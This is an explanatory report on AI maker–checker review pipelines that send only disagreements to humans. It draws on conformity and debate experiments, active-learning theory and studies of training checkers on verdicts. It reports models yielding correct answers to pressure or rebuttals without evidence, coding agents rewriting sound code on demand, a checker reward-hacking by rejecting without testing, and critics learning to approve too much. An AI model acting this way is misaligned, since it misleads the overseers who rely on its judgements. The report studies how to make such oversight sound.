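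In 37% of the cases, the copy changed its answer with nobody to conform to. Among the 3,277 cases where it stayed put when alone, it adopted another copy's answer 29.3% of the time after seeing the answers without any reasoning. This is what Hao and colleagues count as strict conformity. The copies changed their answers in both directions:

| What it took to change the answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
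|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a request to reconsider | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| The others' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| The others' reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Reconsidering alone produced the best ratio of corrections to new errors. The last row covers the copies that kept their answer until they read an argument. For these copies, the arguments caused slightly more errors than they corrected.

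The size of each effect varies a lot between models. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The wording of the request also matters. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the researchers neutrally asked it to answer again and 16.7% when they asked it to reconsider. So even flagging an answer without giving an argument may lead a maker to abandon a correct answer.

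In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate with two controls, using teams of ten copies of small models (7 to 8 billion weights). In one control, each agent revised its own answer without seeing the others'. In the other, the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, which shows whether extra text alone changes their answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured a vulnerability rate, the chance that an agent with a correct answer loses it in the next round, and a recovery rate, the chance that an agent with a wrong answer corrects it.

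Debate made teams of Qwen2.5-7B agents agree more but answer less accurately on difficult science, logic and accounting questions. When the agents revised alone, an average of 81.7% of a team gave the same answer, and the team's vote was correct 66.7% of the time. When they debated, those figures were 90.1% and 60.7%. The same could be happening in a maker–checker pair whose disputes are becoming rarer. On arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers, Qwen scored 58.8% after debate and 63.2% after reading about unrelated problems.

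The worst case was Ministral-3-8B on the arithmetic problems, with a vulnerability rate of 70% and a recovery rate of 10.7%. Its accuracy was 20.7% after debate, compared with 48.3% when its agents revised alone. Conformity hardly explains this, since the agents agreed with each other less after debating than after revising alone. The other agents' text seems to have confused them. Qwen's individual agents recovered more often than they gave up correct answers.

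### When a change of mind is a correction

Despite these failures, letting agents change their answers can fix more errors than it introduces. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) compares the majority answer before and after 6,925 debates, each among three copies of the same model. In 253 debates, a correct majority became a wrong one. In the 6,525 debates among locally run models, keeping the first answers would have prevented 251 such collapses but lost 804 corrections, a net loss of 8.5 percentage points in accuracy.

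How often a model changes its answer is a poor guide to how much harm the changes do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities, while Claude lost 2.2%. Models that reason at length before answering also lost some correct majorities and corrected some wrong ones. When Li and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to medium, it lost 2.2% of its correct majorities instead of 3.1%, and corrected 12% of its wrong majorities instead of 16%.

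Discussion generally corrects an error only if someone in it has the right answer. Hao and colleagues tested this by showing GPT-4o four peer answers and varying how many were correct. Its accuracy was 5.6% with no correct answers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. When a maker and a checker share an error, neither has a correct answer to offer the other, so discussion is unlikely to help.

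An agent also needs to tell good advice from bad. Hao and colleagues tested an instruction that encouraged independent judgement. It raised accuracy by 14.6 points when they used the correct answers to select agents that were right but at high risk of abandoning their answers. When they selected agents without using the correct answers, the instruction reduced both harmful and helpful changes and had no detectable effect on accuracy. A software test or another outside check could indicate which agents are right.

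The experiments conflict on whether discussion beats revising alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna found discussion equal or worse. Hao and colleagues found that the group's vote was 77.35% accurate either way, although discussion used 57% more tokens. Li and colleagues found that revising alone was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than discussion. Most of that gap arises because agents that revise alone more often end up tied, with no majority, and Li and colleagues counted ties as wrong. When they instead gave each tie the average credit for a random choice among the tied answers, revising alone ranged from 1.6 points worse than discussion to 0.4 points better.

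When a maker and a checker split, the dispute goes to a human, and a competent adjudicator will do better than a random choice. Revising alone also led to fewer collapses into a wrong answer. It is therefore attractive where a human can settle the remaining disputes, even though it does worse when the agents must reach an answer by themselves.

### Objections withdrawn after a rebuttal

In many review systems, the maker can respond to the checker's objection before a human sees it. The checker may then withdraw the objection even though it was correct. If it does, there is no dispute to adjudicate, so the error goes through and produces no training example.

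The closest measurements come from Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, who tested whether eight models would abandon their own answers to multiple-choice questions. They collected questions on which two models disagreed and presented one model with the other's answer as an objection from a user. Whenever the first model was wrong, the objection was right. The averages across the eight models were:

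| How the model received the opposing answer | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formal objection, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Both answers side by side, as a judge | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| "Are you sure?" plus the other answer | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Formal objection with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Flat statement of what the answer should be | 75.7% | 92.9% |

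The models gave up wrong answers more readily than correct ones in every condition, so they were responding to more than pressure. But the flat statement, which contained no argument, changed their answers most often. Putting the two answers side by side gave the best balance between corrections gained and correct answers lost.

These models were defending answers rather than flags, and the objection appeared to come from a user, whom they may have more reason to please than they would another agent. As a rough illustration, suppose a checker withdrew its flags at the same rates after seeing a maker's full reasoning. In the hypothetical team with 10,000 items a month, the checker starts with 700 correct flags and 450 false alarms. It would withdraw 316 of the correct flags and 299 of the false alarms, leaving the adjudicator with 535 disputes instead of 1,150. Flag precision would rise from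 61% to 72%, but silent errors would rise from 300 to 616.

A checker is more likely to agree with a wrong answer when it comes with a plausible argument. Hao and colleagues chose cases in which GPT-4o seemed especially easy to mislead and gave several models a peer's wrong answer, with and without a convincing but false explanation. The explanation raised the rate at which models adopted the wrong answer from 64.4% to 87.0% for GPT-4o, from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. Because of this selection, the rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, but a maker that has reasoned its way to a wrong answer will usually have a similar explanation to offer.

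Peer review of scientific papers is a more natural setting, where a referee objects and the author replies. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI reviews science* that AI referees yield to confident rebuttals that contain no evidence. Human referees usually keep their scores, and when they change them, they almost always raise them. At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 and 2025, 75–81% of scores stayed the same after the authors' reply, 17–23% rose and about 1% fell, according to an analysis cited in *AI for Auto-Research* (2026). Neither result shows how many of the abandoned objections were correct.

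The maker can also defer to the checker. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) reports that coding agents keep changing sound code when someone repeats a request for changes, and that they remove code they added only a few turns earlier. If a checker raises a false alarm and the maker rewrites correct code in response, the disagreement ends before the adjudicator can overrule the checker. The checker will also have helped create any bug in the new code.

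## When is it sound to ask humans only about disagreements?

Agreement between two language models is weak evidence that they are right. Under certain assumptions, though, agreement guarantees that the answer is right, so asking a human about anything except disagreements wastes labour. This argument comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning that studies which examples are worth paying someone to label. It is the strongest case for learning from disagreements alone, so it matters which of its assumptions a maker and a checker meet.

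Choosing which cases to investigate can greatly reduce the number of labels humans need to provide. Suppose every payment has a risk score from 0 to 100, and all payments above some unknown cut-off are fraudulent. A team that investigates payments at random needs about $1/\varepsilon$ of them to find a cut-off with an error rate of $\varepsilon$. It could instead sort the payments by score and start with the middle one. If that payment is fraudulent, the cut-off must be lower, so the team next investigates the payment a quarter of the way up the list. Each answer halves the remaining range, so about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ answers are enough. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta compares a million labels for the first method with about 20 for the second.

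### Cases whose answer is already known

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, extended this idea to more complicated rules. Their algorithm, now known as CAL after their initials, starts with a set of candidate rules and takes the cases one at a time:

1. Compare the labels that the surviving candidates give to the new case.
2. If any two candidates differ, ask a human for the label and discard every candidate that got it wrong.
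3. If all the candidates agree, skip the case and keep them all.

If a payment with a score of 30 was legitimate and one with a score of 80 was fraudulent, only cut-offs between 30 and 80 fit both results. They all classify a payment with a score of 20 as legitimate, so CAL doesn't ask a human about it. Some classify a payment with a score of 55 as legitimate and others as fraudulent, so a human investigates it. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) states the principle as "never request a label that can be deduced from information already obtained".

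The deduction works if the true rule is among the candidates at the start and the human labels are correct. CAL then never discards the true rule. When all the remaining candidates give a case the same label, that label is right because the true rule is one of them.

This also limits how often a surviving rule can be wrong. A surviving rule can be wrong only where it differs from the true rule, which also survives, so all its errors lie in the disagreement region, the set of cases on which at least two survivors differ. If the survivors disagree about 2% of cases, none of them can be wrong about more than 2%. In this setting, a falling rate of disagreement guarantees a falling limit on errors.

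### How many labels this takes

The saving depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks as the candidates get closer to the truth. Define the distance between two rules as the share of cases on which they differ, and let $h^*$ be the best rule. The disagreement coefficient is

$$\theta = \sup_{r>0}\frac{\text{share of cases on which rules within distance } r \text{ of } h^* \text{ disagree}}{r}$$

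For cut-offs, the rules within distance $r$ of the best one lie up to $r$ on either side of it. They disagree about a share $2r$ of the cases, so $\theta$ is 2. In general, CAL needs roughly $\theta d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, where $d$ measures the flexibility of the set of rules, while random labelling needs about $d/\varepsilon$. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) describes a version of CAL in which each round of labelling at least halves the disagreement region.

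The coefficient can also be very large. This happens, for example, when fraudulent payments have scores in one narrow band, which contains 1% of all payments, and the candidate rules are all possible bands. A rule that places a tiny band elsewhere differs from the truth on barely more than 1% of payments. Together, such rules disagree about every payment, so $\theta$ is at least 100. CAL must keep asking for labels until it gets one inside the band, which takes about 100 random payments on average, and only then becomes efficient.

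A rare kind of maker error is like that narrow band. CAL would keep sending work to a human until it found an example of the error. If the maker and checker both miss this kind of error, they agree from the start and send the human nothing.

### A committee of two

Tracking every surviving candidate is impractical for all but simple rules. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky's query by committee (1992) compares only two candidates at a time. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) shows when this method succeeds.

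For each new case, the algorithm draws two rules at random from the surviving candidates. If they give the same label, it skips the case. If they differ, a human supplies the label, and the algorithm discards every candidate that got it wrong. It stops after a long enough run of agreements.

This looks much like a comparison design, in which the checker does the maker's task independently. Here too, disagreement says something about errors. Freund and colleagues assume that the true rule is itself a random draw from the same distribution as the candidates. A committee member then differs from the truth exactly as often as it differs from another member, so the disagreement rate equals the error rate. After $n$ labels, the algorithm may stop once it has seen more than

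$$t_n = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{\pi^2(n+1)^2}{3\delta}$$

agreements in a row. With 20 labels, a target error rate of 1% and $\delta$ set to 5%, that is about 1,028 agreements. The chance that the algorithm ever stops with an error rate above the target is less than $\delta/2$, or 2.5%.

The fresh draws are essential. If a share $F$ of the candidates classify a case as fraudulent, two random draws differ with probability $2F(1-F)$. Even when only 5% of candidates dissent, the case has a 9.5% chance of reaching a human. A maker and a checker, by contrast, are the same two models every time, so if both hold the majority view on a case, it never reaches a human. Language models vary from run to run, but repeated runs of one model are not a random sample of all the rules that fit the verdicts.

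Freund and colleagues also show that a learner can get informative labels and still be inaccurate. In their example, cases come in two equally common kinds, each with its own cut-off. A learner that always asks about the first kind can halve the set of remaining candidates with every label and still learn nothing about the second. If the second cut-off could be anywhere, a randomly chosen remaining candidate gets a third of the second kind wrong on average, or 17% of all cases, however many labels the learner gets. Query by committee avoids this because its randomly drawn candidates keep disagreeing about the second kind, so it asks about those cases too. A team whose checker only ever objects to one kind of work gets no such disagreements to warn it about errors in the other kinds.

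### What a maker and a checker lack

When two models share mistakes, how often they disagree with each other doesn't reliably show how often either is wrong. In the FDA's example, two diagnostic tests disagreed about nine people, but the older test was wrong about 15.

Cohn and colleagues trained two neural networks on the same labels, but pushed one to classify as few cases as possible as positive and the other as many as possible. They did this by adding random unlabelled cases to the training data, marked all negative for one network and all positive for the other, and giving these cases less influence than the real labels. They then asked for labels only where the networks disagreed. On a task of predicting whether an electrical power system was secure, they chose 2,000 of 2,500 training examples this way and got an error rate of 4.21%, compared with 4.82% for random examples.

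The equivalent for a maker–checker pair would be a checker that flags as much as it can without contradicting past verdicts. It would raise many false alarms, but an output it didn't flag would be more likely to be correct than one passed by a checker that resembles the maker.

Even opposite extremes cover only part of the possible disagreement. Cohn and colleagues warned that with a complex network, the full disagreement region can include every case until the network has already learned the task well. A language model with billions of weights can fit the same verdicts in a vast number of ways, and those versions would probably disagree about almost everything else. CAL, applied faithfully, would then send nearly all the work to humans. The theory doesn't justify the labour that a maker–checker team saves by consulting only two candidates.

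Wrong verdicts cause a different problem. In the payments example, suppose scores are spread evenly, the true cut-off is 50, and an adjudicator mistakenly clears a fraudulent payment with a score of 70. CAL then discards every cut-off below 70, including the true one. The remaining cut-offs all classify payments below 70 as legitimate, so CAL never asks about those payments and no later label can correct the mistake. The algorithm settles just above 70 and gets about 20% of payments wrong, even though its disagreements disappear. *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019) describes this as the irreversible risk of eliminating the best rule.

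The same can happen without any careless verdict if no candidate can express the true rule. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) points out that CAL may then never find the best available candidate, even with unlimited labels. Later algorithms keep every candidate whose error rate so far is within some margin of the best. This margin has to be large. With 1,000 candidates and a 5% risk of failure, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 50 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 5.7 points after 100,000.

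Such algorithms can also treat agreed cases as settled, as a team does when it adds undisputed work to the training data as correct. Dasgupta explains why this is harmless when all the remaining candidate rules agree. Even if the assumed label is wrong, it changes every candidate's error count by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. When only a maker and a checker agree, many other plausible rules remain. If one of them would have caught the error, the assumed label counts against it.

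Disputes may not be the most useful cases to learn from. Similar models tend to differ on borderline cases. For a simple type of classifier with many input variables, Tifrea, Clarysse and Yang proved that labelling the cases nearest the decision boundary can work worse than labelling randomly chosen ones, even when every label is correct.

### The group that nobody asks about

Many practical methods keep one current rule and send humans the cases on which it is least certain. Dasgupta uses a small example to show how this can go wrong permanently. The cases lie along a line in four groups, and the learner must choose a single cut-off. Here is the example in terms of payments, ordered from lowest to highest risk score. The even split of the third group follows from the error rates Dasgupta gives.

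| Group | Share of payments | Truth | Learner's final answer | Best cut-off's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| 2 | 5% | Fraudulent | Legitimate (wrong) | Fraudulent |
| 3, lower half | 2.5% | Legitimate | Legitimate | Fraudulent (wrong) |
| 3, upper half | 2.5% | Fraudulent | Fraudulent | Fraudulent |
| 4 | 45% | Fraudulent | Fraudulent | Fraudulent |

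The learner starts with a few random labels. With ten labels, there is a 35% chance that all of them come from the two large outer groups. When that happens, the first cut-off falls near the middle of the line, inside group 3. The learner is least certain about payments near its cut-off, so it keeps asking about group 3. It ends up with a 5% error rate when 2.5% was possible. More labels don't help, because the learner is confident about group 2 and never asks about it.

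A maker and a checker can make the same errors, as they do here in group 2. If the maker's cut-off is at the bottom of group 3 and the checker's is at the top, they disagree about the whole group, which is 5% of payments, and each is wrong about 7.5% of payments. Training on the verdicts moves both cut-offs to the middle of the group. Disputes fall from 5% to zero, and each agent's error rate falls from 7.5% to 5%. But adjudicators were already correcting the errors in group 3, so the finished work has the same 5% error rate before and after training, and all the remaining errors are in group 2.

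In an experiment by Cohn and colleagues, a neural network had to learn the outline of two separate triangles. When the first random sample missed one triangle, querying only the cases the network was uncertain about could keep missing it through ten rounds.

An algorithm that keeps all plausible cut-offs avoids this problem. If only the outer groups have been labelled, cut-offs on both sides of group 2 remain plausible. They classify group 2 differently, so its cases go to a human. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) offers another remedy. Its algorithm first groups similar unlabelled cases into clusters. It can choose which cluster to ask about, but must pick the case within that cluster at random. It asks about a cluster less often once the labels there look uniform. This would uncover the low-scoring fraud quickly if group 2 formed its own cluster.

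### Weights correct for rare labels but not for missing ones

A more general repair is to leave every choice partly to chance and then correct for the odds. In the algorithm of Beygelzimer and colleagues, each case $t$ gets a probability $p_t$ of going to a human. If the human labels it, it enters the training data with weight $1/p_t$, so that a case with a one-in-fifty chance counts for fifty. The estimated average loss of a rule over $T$ cases is

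$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\ell_t$$

where $\ell_t$ is the rule's loss on case $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if a human labelled the case and 0 otherwise. On average $Q_t$ equals $p_t$, so the two cancel and the estimate is right on average. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) separates the two parts of the method: the weights correct the bias, while the random selection ensures that no area drops out entirely.

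The hypothetical team's agents handle 10,000 items a month, with 700 caught errors and 300 silent ones. Humans see every flagged item, so each has a weight of 1. If they also check a random 2% of the work that the checker passed, they will find about six silent errors. Each of these has a weight of 50, which gives the correct estimate of 300. An estimate based on six errors is very uncertain but not systematically wrong.

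If no one checks passed work, $p$ is zero for all 300 silent errors, so the weight $1/p$ is undefined and there is no label to apply it to. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) gives a formula for the resulting error. The estimate is too low by the total loss on the never-labelled cases divided by the number of all cases. For this team that is 300 out of 10,000, or 3%, which is the silent error rate. The maker's error rate would be estimated at 7% instead of 10%.

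The one exception is that $p$ can safely be zero where every plausible rule agrees. Beygelzimer and colleagues recommend setting $p$ according to how much the surviving candidates' predictions differ, which can make it zero where they all agree. Their guarantee still holds because, with high probability, the best candidate is among the survivors. Agreement between one maker and one checker isn't enough to establish that every plausible rule agrees.

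Farquhar and colleagues suggest a small practical change, which is to pick a case uniformly at random with some small probability and otherwise use whatever selection method the team prefers.

### When the bias helps

Correcting the bias doesn't always produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues compared training with and without corrective weights. The weights clearly helped linear regression, which can only fit a straight line. Without them, unusual points pulled the line away from most of the data. But the corrective weights made neural networks that classified images, with about 80,000 parameters, slightly worse or left them about the same.

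This is because two biases partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Active learning picks unusually hard examples, which pushes the loss up. Correcting only the second bias leaves the first with nothing to offset it. Farquhar and colleagues do recommend the correction for testing a finished model, because the model no longer adapts to the examples.

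A large model fine-tuned on a few thousand verdicts may behave more like the neural networks than like the straight line. If so, the team could lose little by training without sampling weights, though it would still need them to estimate an error rate. But the bias helped by giving hard cases extra influence in experiments where every case had some chance of selection. It doesn't make up for missing cases that had no chance of being selected.

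### When an earlier decision hides the outcome

The same gap appears wherever a decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. If a judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have offended while free. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained on such data estimates a narrower probability than its users think. It learns $P(Y \mid X, D=1)$ instead of $P(Y \mid X)$, where $Y$ is the outcome, $X$ is the known facts and $D=1$ is a decision that reveals the outcome. In a maker–checker pair, the revealing decision is the checker's flag, so training on verdicts teaches a model how likely work is to be wrong given that the checker objected to it.

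Standard corrections assume that every case has some chance of being labelled. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails because experts are certain about some cases. For example, all judges will detain a defendant whom the law bars from release, so no outcome data exist for such defendants. The researchers propose using the experts' consistent decisions as the missing labels. They train a model to predict the human decision, and where the predicted chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome is below a small threshold, they treat the humans' judgement as the truth. They then weight the remaining cases as usual.

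They tested this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children in records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and the outcome was whether a child was placed outside the home within two years. On the real data, the proposal made no difference to overall performance, probably because there were few calls that staff would almost certainly reject. It worked well on partly simulated data, in which the researchers had made the confident rejections correct. The experiment therefore shows that consistent decisions are useful labels when they are right, but it can't show how often they are right.

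De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) took the idea further in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. Only one worker handles each call, so the researchers inferred consistency by testing whether a prediction depended on the past decisions of many workers or just a few. Learning from consistent decisions improved precision for children whom staff considered at high risk but whose risk the placement records didn't fully capture. The main weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that experts may be consistent because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and the observed data alone can't rule this out.

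For AI agents, the equivalent would be accepting work as correct when several checkers pass it. In the hypothetical team, 3.4% of the work that the single checker passes is wrong. If a second checker has the same recall and false alarm rate and errs independently of the first, only 1.1% of the work that both pass is wrong. If the two miss exactly the same errors but raise false alarms independently, the figure is 3.6%, slightly more than with one checker, because the second checker rejects some correct work and catches no additional errors. So unanimous approval deserves trust only if the checkers tend to miss different errors, or if something outside them, such as a legal rule or a reliable software test, explains why they agree.

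Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) found that when labels are wrong more often for one group than for another, collecting extra data through active learning could make a model's bias worse. Performance gaps measured with those labels could also point to the wrong group as the disadvantaged one. One of the paper's examples is the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen through the skin. The device missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients, and more readings from it would not have revealed the difference.

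## What does a checker learn from being upheld or overruled?

Each verdict shows whether one of the checker's flags was right. Over thousands of disputes, training on verdicts can improve the checker's estimates of which work is wrong. It also changes how likely an error must be before the checker raises a flag, and this change follows directly from how the team scores the verdicts.

### The flagging threshold

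Suppose an upheld flag earns the checker 1 point, an overruled flag costs it $c$ points, and silence earns nothing. If the checker estimates the probability of an error at $p$, a flag earns $p - c(1-p)$ points on average. That is better than silence when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 3$, the threshold is 0.75, so training rewards the checker for passing work that is 70% likely to be wrong.

Now suppose that each missed error also costs $m$ points. Silence then earns $-mp$ on average instead of 0, and the threshold falls to

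$$p > \frac{c}{1+c+m}$$

With $c = 3$ and $m = 6$, it is 0.30. The hypothetical team has 10,000 items a month, of which 1,000 are wrong. Suppose the checker's estimates are accurate and divide these items into three groups: 400 with a 90% chance of an error, 800 with a 50% chance, and 8,800 with a chance of just under 3%.

| | No penalty for misses (threshold 0.75) | Penalty of 6 (threshold 0.30) |
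|---|---|---|
| Flags | 400 | 1,200 |
| Upheld | 360 | 760 |
| Overruled | 40 | 440 |
| Flag precision | 90% | 63% |
| Silent errors | 640 | 240 |

The checker recognises errors equally well in both columns. Without the penalty, flagging the middle group would earn 400 points for upheld flags and lose 1,200 for overruled ones. Training therefore teaches the checker to pass all 800 items, including 400 errors.

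A team can penalize a missed error only if somebody finds it, and the verdicts don't include any misses. The team can partly get around this, without finding any misses, by raising the reward for an upheld flag from 1 to $1+m$. This gives the same threshold as a penalty of $m$ for each miss, because the checker's choice depends only on the difference between its rewards for flagging an error and for passing it. With a reward of 7 for an upheld flag and a penalty of 3 for an overruled one, the checker should again flag everything with more than a 0.30 probability of being wrong.

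The larger reward doesn't correct bad estimates, though. In the example, 240 errors are in the group that the checker rates as almost certainly fine, and it flags none of them at either threshold. Reinforcement learning tries out varied behaviour, so a checker that flags some kind of error one time in ten will learn from the occasional upheld flag to flag that kind more often. If it never flags that kind, it gets no verdicts on it and its estimate stays too low.

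The same threshold appears in research on when a language model should answer a question rather than admit that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling models to answer only if they are more than $t$ confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a mistake. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3, as in the example above. According to the paper, most benchmarks have no such penalty, so guessing is the best policy. Similarly, a checker that lost nothing for an overruled flag would do best to flag everything.

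*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trains models with an equivalent rule, and warns that the rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it estimates its chance of success accurately. This limitation matters more for a checker trained on verdicts, because the checker gets no feedback on its estimates for the work it passes.

### A penalty for misses, tested

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, tested a penalty for misses on Arbiter, a checker for programming-contest solutions. Arbiter reads a problem and a program, runs tests it chooses, and accepts or rejects the program. A rejection usually has to include an input on which the program fails. The researchers trained one version with no extra penalty for accepting a wrong program and another with a penalty of 0.5.

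They compared the two on 630 programs for the harder contest problems, 420 of them wrong. The published rates imply these counts:

| | No extra penalty | Penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs accepted (silent errors) | 46 | 31 |
| Correct programs rejected (false alarms) | 49 | 78 |

The penalty removed a third of the silent errors but added 29 false alarms. Deng and colleagues left it out of the final version, partly because a false alarm can throw away a correct program when Arbiter is choosing between several. They could choose whether to use the penalty because official tests had checked every training program, including the ones Arbiter accepted.

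When the reward depended only on the verdict, Arbiter also drifted towards rejecting programs without testing them, a shortcut that earned reward because 85% of the programs in the training data were wrong. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one. The training reward kept rising, while accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. In most maker–checker pairs, the majority of the work is correct, so the equivalent shortcut would be to pass everything.

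Deng and colleagues removed the shortcut by rewarding evidence. A correct rejection alone earned 0.05, while an input that broke the program earned 0.75. The trained Arbiter judged 87.4% of a benchmark's programs correctly, up from 71.4%. A team could similarly require a failing test with each flag, which would also make disputes easier to settle. But this helps only with flags, because the absence of a failing test doesn't prove that a program is right.

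### Critics trained with an answer key

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how a reward shapes a checker. It uses two models, an actor and a critic. The actor answers a mathematics question. The critic reads both the question and the answer, judges whether the answer is right, and suggests improvements. The actor then revises its answer. Only the critic learns, so the experiment doesn't show how the actor would adapt.

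An obvious way to train the critic is to reward it for what happens to the actor's answer. Xi and colleagues tried three such rewards on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with a model of 3 billion weights:

| Original answer → revised answer | Reward for a correct revision | Reward for improvement | Reward for correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
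| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | -1 | 0 |

The first two rewards made the critic too conservative. It mostly encouraged the actor to keep its answers, so the actor changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones but corrected few additional wrong ones. The third reward made the critic too aggressive. The actor corrected more wrong answers, but the critic also led it to abandon correct ones. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

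Xi and colleagues blame the failures on rewards that depend on the revision and never directly on the critic's judgement. The flagging threshold helps to explain the direction of each failure. The first two rewards create the same incentive because both give one point more for a right revision than for a wrong one, whatever the original answer was. Suppose that criticism is three times as likely to spoil a right answer as to repair a wrong one, which is plausible for a small actor that follows criticism but struggles with the mathematics. Criticism then raises the expected reward only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be wrong. Under the third reward, spoiling a right answer lowers the reward by only 0.2, so the threshold drops to 37.5%.

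The remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic earns a point whenever its judgement of the original answer matches the answer key, and the revision doesn't count. In the second, it earns points for a correct revision but keeps a smaller reward for correct judgements, and a further term in the formula discourages it from moving far from the first-stage critic. These are the results for a model with 7 billion weights on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems:

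| Critic | MATH: final answers correct | MATH: judgements correct | GSM8K: final answers correct | GSM8K: judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | 75.7% | – |
| Trained on example critiques only | 51.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 79.4% |
| CTRL (indirect reward) | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 90.4% |

On a third set, AQuA's multiple-choice questions, the critic raised accuracy by only 2.4 points. The average gain over the three sets was 9.0 points. Rewarding the critic directly for its judgements mattered in both stages. When Xi and colleagues removed this reward from the second stage, along with the term that kept the critic close to its first-stage version, the smaller critic's judgement accuracy on AQuA fell from 68.2% after the first stage to 61.6% after the second.

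The results on unfamiliar questions are more worrying. TheoremQA contains problems from mathematics, engineering, physics and finance, and the critics hadn't trained on it. A stronger actor, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answered 21.6% of its questions correctly without a critic, so a critic that approved every answer would have been right 21.6% of the time. The two critics trained with indirect rewards scored 22.4% and 21.3%, and the one trained only on examples scored 24.4%. Critics that approve nearly everything would get scores like these, though other patterns of judgement could produce them too. Since the critic trained only on examples did about as badly, the indirect rewards probably failed to correct a tendency to approve too much, rather than causing it. Critique-RL did far better, at 51.1%, but was still wrong about half the time.

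Indirect rewards don't always harm judgement. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CTRL, a method that trains code critics by rewarding them when the revised program passes its tests. The critic first learned from example critiques written with the test results in view. The reward stage then cut the share of programs broken by revision from 3.0% to 0.9% and raised the share repaired from 3.5% to 4.7%. The critic also became slightly better at identifying failing programs, with its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rising from 41.3% to 45.0%.

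These experiments all trained checkers under favourable conditions, because an answer key or a set of tests determined the reward for every item. If Critique-RL's critic approves a wrong answer, it loses the point for judgement and usually the point for the revision too. Even so, two of the three indirect rewards produced a critic that approved too much. A checker trained only on verdicts loses no reward when it approves a wrong answer, so its training gives it even less incentive to object.

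### A filter trained on developers' reactions

Companies that run AI code reviewers rarely have a record of which comments are correct, but they can see how developers react to them. Atlassian, which makes the code-hosting service Bitbucket, used these reactions to train a filter for its code reviewer. A large language model drafts comments on a pull request. The filter, a much smaller model called the comment ranker, then gives each draft a score from 0 to 1, and the system posts only the comments that score above a threshold.

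Atlassian trained the ranker on more than 53,000 of the reviewer's earlier comments. A comment counted as good if the pull request's author later changed the line it referred to. With the ranker, the share of comments that led to such a change rose to 40–45%, close to the share for human reviewers, about 45%. In *RovoDev Code Reviewer*, Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026) report more exact figures for the same product: in mid-July 2025, 38.70% of its comments led to a change, compared with 44.45% of human comments.

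Neither account measures how many defects went unreported because the ranker hid a comment. Suppose the language model drafts 1,000 comments, and developers would act on 330 of them. If one filter hides only 175 useless comments, developers act on 40% of the 825 that remain. If another hides 310 useless comments and 90 useful ones, developers also act on 40% of the 600 that remain. The rate doesn't show that the second filter lost 90 improvements. Atlassian reports that coverage stayed about the same, so a sharp drop in the number of comments is unlikely, but coverage doesn't show which comments were hidden.

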